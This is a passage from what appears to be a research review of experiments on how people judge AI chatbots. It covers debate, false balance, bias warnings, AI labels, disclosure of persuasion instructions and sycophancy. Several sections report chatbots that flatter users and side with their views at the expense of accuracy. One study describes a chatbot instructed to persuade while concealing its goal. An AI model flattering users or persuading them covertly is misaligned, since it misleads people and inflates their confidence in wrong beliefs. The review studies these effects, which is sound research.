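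Debate also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, though their confidence remained poorly calibrated. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better. People scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the single adviser, while someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25.

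In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models and 507 people. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and each person saw one session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and changed from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser. The adviser again argued for both right and wrong answers.

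The debate group's low starting point may exaggerate its gain. With two choices, guessing gives 50% on average, so a group that starts at 41% partly through bad luck would tend to improve anyway. Two other groups read debates before discussing them with other people or with AIs. They started near 50% and gained 11 and 4 points from the debates, but neither gain was statistically significant. With all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which suggests a real but smaller benefit.

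Because reading a debate takes time, a developer might have another AI pick the winner instead. Carro and colleagues found that this was unreliable. Debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance. A user who saw only the AI judge's verdict would also be unable to weigh the arguments.

### Balance and trust

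People may trust a chatbot more when it includes their side. Participants in the political citation experiment trusted moderate answers about as much as answers from their own side. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies by Shreya Dubey of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues on people who believe conspiracy theories.

Dubey and colleagues built a chatbot called Infobot that offered eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and four opposed climate action or presented climate change as a hoax. Participants chose headlines and read short summaries of the articles. In a study of 177 Americans, people with strong general conspiracy beliefs trusted Infobot more than people with weak beliefs did, and were more eager to use such a chatbot again. A second study, of 58 people, found the same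 for conspiracy beliefs about climate change specifically.

These results do not show that balance caused the trust, because nobody used a version of Infobot with only mainstream articles. They also do not show that people learned anything. Both groups in the larger study opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles, but those with strong conspiracy beliefs spent less time reading the mainstream ones. That group may have trusted Infobot because it offered articles they already agreed with.

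Dubey herself told Dolan that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could legitimise misinformation. Journalists call this false balance, which means presenting positions as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

False balance can mislead even a careful reader. If she treats the eight headlines as independent and equally reliable reports, the four on each side cancel out, and her belief does not change. But an editor chose the equal split, so she cannot infer from it how the scientific evidence divides.

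Infobot placed the two positions side by side, whereas Rahman and colleagues' debaters could challenge each other's evidence. Whether the sides can rebut each other may matter more than the number of viewpoints. An experiment could test this by giving people the same opposing claims with and without a rebuttal, then measuring trust and accuracy.

### Which contested claims call for several views

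None of these experiments compared ways of showing disagreement on claims about parties, elections or immigration, so the choice of format for each kind of contested claim has to rest partly on argument rather than experimental results.

When the evidence has settled a question, such as whether every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for citizens, the main argument for including the losing side is that people who believe it want their reasons answered. The conspiracy experiments suggest that addressing those reasons works. The argument against is that giving both sides equal space implies that they have equal evidence. One side was always right in Rahman and colleagues' debates, yet participants still misjudged 30% of claims afterward. A chatbot could instead state the finding first, then explain the main objection and why it fails.

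Showing several views is easier to justify when the evidence is unsettled, because a single verdict would hide the dispute. But a bare list of conflicting studies lets users pick the one they like, and it gives a small new study the same prominence as a large review. Users also need to know which evidence is stronger and why the findings differ, for example because the studies cover different workers or periods.

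The claim "Immigration is bad for American workers" also involves a value judgement, and a chatbot can fairly set out several positions on that judgement. But if each position comes with its own selection of facts, employment figures may start to look like matters of opinion too. Giving the evidence once, before any of the positions, would reduce that risk.

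## Experiments on AI labels, perceived political bias and flattery

People also judge an answer by what they believe about the system that wrote it. Some experiments keep the answers the same and change what people learn beforehand, such as that the chatbot favours the other party. Others change how readily the chatbot agrees with the user. Warnings of political bias made accurate claims less persuasive, and users saw chatbots that took their side as unbiased. Most of these experiments used political topics, usually policy opinions rather than facts.

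### Warning people that ChatGPT is biased

All 2,144 Americans in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that each job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for a US citizen. In December 2025 and January 2026, they each discussed one misconception with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to make up evidence.

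Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random. Belief in the misconception ran from 0 to 4.

| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in belief | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 points | – |
| General notice that AI systems can be biased | about 1.2 points | No clear change |
| Warning that ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | 0.93 points | 23% |
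| Same warning, with details about OpenAI's chief executive | 0.86 points | 28% |

The longest warning used true information about Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect President Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had donated $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

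The 95% intervals for the two warnings overlap (16% to 40% for the 28% reduction, and 9% to 35% for the shorter warning), so the details about Altman may have added nothing. The longest warning also reduced complete reversals, in which people gave up the misconception entirely or switched to the economists' position, from 34.4% to 22.1%.

Republicans who saw no information were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warnings raised this suspicion in both parties and largely closed the gap. They reduced persuasion by statistically similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, and among strong and weak partisans.

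People who distrusted the chatbot stayed engaged in the conversation, and after the longest warning they wrote more and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured how much people argued by having a language model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the more argumentative participant. Using a similar comparison, they found little evidence that people became more dismissive.

General trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10 standard deviations after the longest warning, less than half the effect on belief in the misconception (0.22).

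### Whether the discount was reasonable

ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' consensus, so people who resisted it mostly ended up with less accurate beliefs. By that standard, the warnings caused underreliance, though people still changed their views almost three quarters as much as they did without a warning.

An average discount of this size could be a rational response to even a mild suspicion of bias. Suppose a user is 90% sure of a misconception, and a chatbot that she thinks is right 80% of the time says it is false. Under Bayes' rule, her belief should fall by 21 points, to 69%. A fall 28% smaller, to 75%, would be right if she suspected that the chatbot wrongly rejects 27% of true claims like this one, instead of 20%.

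But suspecting a source of bias does not justify discounting its arguments when they go against its supposed leaning. For example, a Republican who supports rent control and believes ChatGPT leans left should give it more weight when it tells her that rent control harms the supply of affordable housing. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception fitted the participant's party. This suggests that some people were resisting a source they saw as being on the other side rather than correcting for its likely errors.

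The evidence for this is not conclusive. The researchers had to decide which misconceptions belonged to which party, and that choice is debatable for "Buy American" policies, which politicians in both parties promote. The warning may also have made people doubt ChatGPT's competence in general, which would justify trusting it somewhat less on every topic. DiGiuseppe and Robison think motivated reasoning fits the transcripts best, but a person with honest doubts might also ask more questions and raise more objections.

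The warnings gave people little useful information. Republicans were told that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, so at least one group was misinformed about its overall leaning. Neither group was told how often ChatGPT was wrong about economics, which users would need to know to discount its answers by the right amount.

One of the six misconceptions, that the federal government *should* cut spending in hard times as a household must, is partly a value judgement. Someone who still believed this after hearing that deficits can help manage the economy had not necessarily made a factual mistake.

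ChatGPT always argued for the consensus, so the experiment does not show whether the same warning would protect people from a false claim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which AI literacy warnings reduced political persuasion by about 2 points, from an average shift of 8.4 points without a warning. Such warnings would not help people tell true arguments from false ones if they weakened both equally, though the title describes the effect as protection.

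An explicit warning may matter more than subtler signs of bias. He and colleagues built fact-checking chatbots with political leanings, and coloured badges marked each cited source as left-leaning or right-leaning. Even so, the chatbots' leaning had little effect, unlike Grok's name.

### Labels that identify text as AI-made

A label such as "AI-generated" is a neutral description of the source. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this label on news headlines. In their first experiment, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Half the headlines were the original human-written versions, and ChatGPT wrote the rest from the full articles. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they were to share it.

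The label lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average. It had a similar effect on true and false headlines, and on headlines that people had actually written. It therefore made people more sceptical without helping them tell true headlines from false ones.

Labelling false headlines as "false" lowered their ratings by 9.33 points, more than three times the effect of labelling them as AI-generated. Ratings of true headlines, which had no label in that group, did not change significantly, so discernment improved. Labelling a false AI-written headline as false is therefore far more useful than labelling it only as AI-generated.

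A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, examined why the AI label had an effect. Some participants learned that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had polished the text. Others learned that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. In both groups, the label had no significant effect. It lowered ratings only when people learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or when they received no definition. Without a definition, people seem to assume that no human was involved.

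AI labels did not make policy messages less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved support for the policy by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Judgements of the message's accuracy did not differ significantly either, though nearly everyone believed the label.

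These results are compatible, partly because the effect on headlines was so small. Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of about 3 points, so it could have missed one of 2.66. The experiments also used different material. A policy message gives reasons that readers can assess, whereas a bare headline gives them almost nothing to judge except its plausibility. Altay and Gilardi also removed the news outlet's name, so the label was one of the few clues left. The label on the policy messages described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some of the suspicion.

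The studies also measured different outcomes. Someone can rate a source or message less favourably and still be persuaded by its argument. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after the message and found no such penalty. Li and Aral also relied on ratings, and found a small and uncertain drop in trust for text presented as AI search.

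### Revealing the chatbot's instructions

People in a live conversation with an AI already know what it is, so an AI label gives them no new information. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 UK adults. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the side it would take, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its goal.

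| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% thought they had seen one. At least 98% of participants in every group recognised that they had talked to an AI.

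Revealing the instructions halved the chatbot's influence. As with the warnings about ChatGPT's politics, people argued more and did not leave the conversation sooner. Users have more reason to discount the chatbot's support here, because a chatbot with these instructions would support the policy whatever the evidence. Its support therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the facts it presents can justify a change of mind, and the user now knows that it chose them to suit one side.

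The experiment does not show whether people discounted weak arguments more than strong ones. The policies were also matters of opinion, chosen because chatbots had been persuasive on them before. Such a disclosure works only if the company describes its instructions honestly. A general-purpose chatbot may have no instruction to persuade anyone, in which case the company has nothing comparable to disclose and people can detect any slant only from the chatbot's answers.

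### Which answers people see as slanted

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested whether people notice a slant in ordinary answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

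*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's models, whose average slant was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. They saw the second most left-leaning slant in answers from xAI, the company behind Grok, despite its public commitment to unbiased output. A company's reputation can thus be a poor guide to how people see its models' answers when its name is hidden, though these models date from 2025 or earlier.

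An answer can seem slanted without containing factual errors. On the death penalty, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an answer that supported abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and left out victims' families and the debate over deterrence. Readers could fairly call such an answer one-sided even if every sentence in it were defensible.

The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. On the death penalty, an answer from one of Google's models included strong arguments on both sides and the fact that US states remain divided. People saw less bias in the neutral answers, trusted them more and were more willing to use the models that produced them. The fall in perceived bias was especially clear among Republicans.

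This higher trust seems justified for questions of value, where a neutral answer gives readers more of what they need to decide. But the same instruction could produce false balance on settled facts. Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that people may see even a plain statement of fact as biased. The team planned to test this on questions with clear answers.

Developers that measure only perceived bias would therefore have a reason to hedge on unwelcome facts.

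### Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot can also seem fair because it agrees with its user. Researchers call the tendency to agree with and flatter users "sycophancy". *AI Pandering* found that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the political views of simulated users, and other researchers have tested how real people respond to sycophancy.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to affirm the participant's view, told it to challenge that view, or gave it no special instructions. A comparison group talked to the model about cats and dogs. In the second experiment, participants discussed abortion, immigration and healthcare with GPT-5.

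*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. Challenging chatbots made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

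The third experiment separated facts from flattery. Some chatbots supported or challenged people's views with facts, and others did so without any. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme than challenging ones did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Someone who learns to ignore compliments could therefore still be misled by a one-sided selection of evidence.

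The rise in certainty is harder to defend than the more extreme opinions on abortion, which are not factual errors. When a chatbot affirms every user, its agreement is not evidence that a user is right, and the one-sided facts it gives justify little extra confidence.

### How agreement can raise trust and lower accuracy

Suppose a user has views on 100 true-or-false claims, and 60 of those views are correct. She consults a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, whatever she believes. When they disagree, she adopts its answer half the time. A second version of the chatbot is the same, except that it agrees with her in three quarters of the cases where the first would have disagreed.

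| | Independent chatbot | Agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match her view | 56 | 89 |
| Answers that are right | 80 | 65 |
| Wrong beliefs it confirms (of 40) | 8 | 32 |
| Her correct beliefs afterwards | 70 | 62.5 |

If she judges a chatbot by how often it agrees with her, she will trust the second version much more, even though it leaves her with fewer correct beliefs and confirms four times as many of her mistakes. Even if she accepted its answer in every disagreement, she would have only 65 correct beliefs, fewer than with the first version.

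The agreeable chatbot does improve her accuracy slightly, from 60% to 62.5%, so a study that compared it only with no chatbot could conclude that it helps. Its main harm is that it can make her overconfident. When the independent version agrees with a view she holds at 60%, her confidence should rise to about 86% by Bayes' rule. Agreement from the agreeable version should raise it only to about 64%, but she may go to 86% anyway if she does not know which version she is using. Disagreement is equally informative from either version, because the agreeable one disagrees only when the independent one would have.

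Experiments outside politics have found similar patterns. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, people who discussed personal conflicts with an agreeable AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they still trusted and preferred the agreeable models. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices working on technical problems changed more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones with a less sycophantic chatbot than with a more sycophantic one. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Trust gained through flattery is therefore likely to hurt users most when the chatbot's answer is wrong.

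### Whether users prefer flattery

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They tested how often each version answered correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly pressed it to change its answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one version.

| Instructions to the model | Right answers after pressure | Discussions that left people less confident |
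|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| None | 59.6% | 3.6% |
| Be supportive, with gentle criticism | 44.7% | 7.0% |
| Agree even at the expense of accuracy | 8.7% | 9.7% |

All four versions were about equally accurate on neutral questions with no pressure. The version that was most accurate under pressure earned less trust than the standard one (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5), and people found it less respectful than any of the others. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions.

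These results do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy test and the discussions used different questions. The instructions also changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed. The two sycophantic versions earned no more trust than the standard one, perhaps because the standard one was already agreeable. In one test, the standard version sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a neutral model.

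Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that a mildly sycophantic chatbot can still improve judgement. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money with a stranger. Participants stated which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it drew people with opposite leanings closer together, and on tasks with a right answer it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

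The likely reason is that the chatbot flattered people but also gave them information they had overlooked. When Conlon and Schwardmann made it more sycophantic, it drew people together less, and participants found it less useful and enjoyable. Few of the tasks were political, and participants had little reason to defend a side. A partisan might remember the supportive points and ignore the rest.

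These findings suggest that people dislike being challenged more than they enjoy extra flattery. That would also explain why people trusted neutral answers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, since a chatbot that answers neutrally does not tell anyone they are wrong. Correcting a firmly held political misconception is harder, because the chatbot has to disagree with the user to be accurate.

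Knowing that chatbots flatter may help users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) found that simulated users who suspected sycophancy became confident in a false belief much less often than those who did not, though sycophancy still misled some who suspected it. Real people may respond less, since the general notice about AI bias had no clear effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

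A user can also test for flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) notes that a chatbot is likely to agree whether someone asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. A voter could say in one conversation that she believes immigrants take jobs from citizens, say in another that she believes they create jobs, and ask each time whether she is right. If the chatbot agrees both times, she can't rely on its agreement and should look at the evidence it cites instead.
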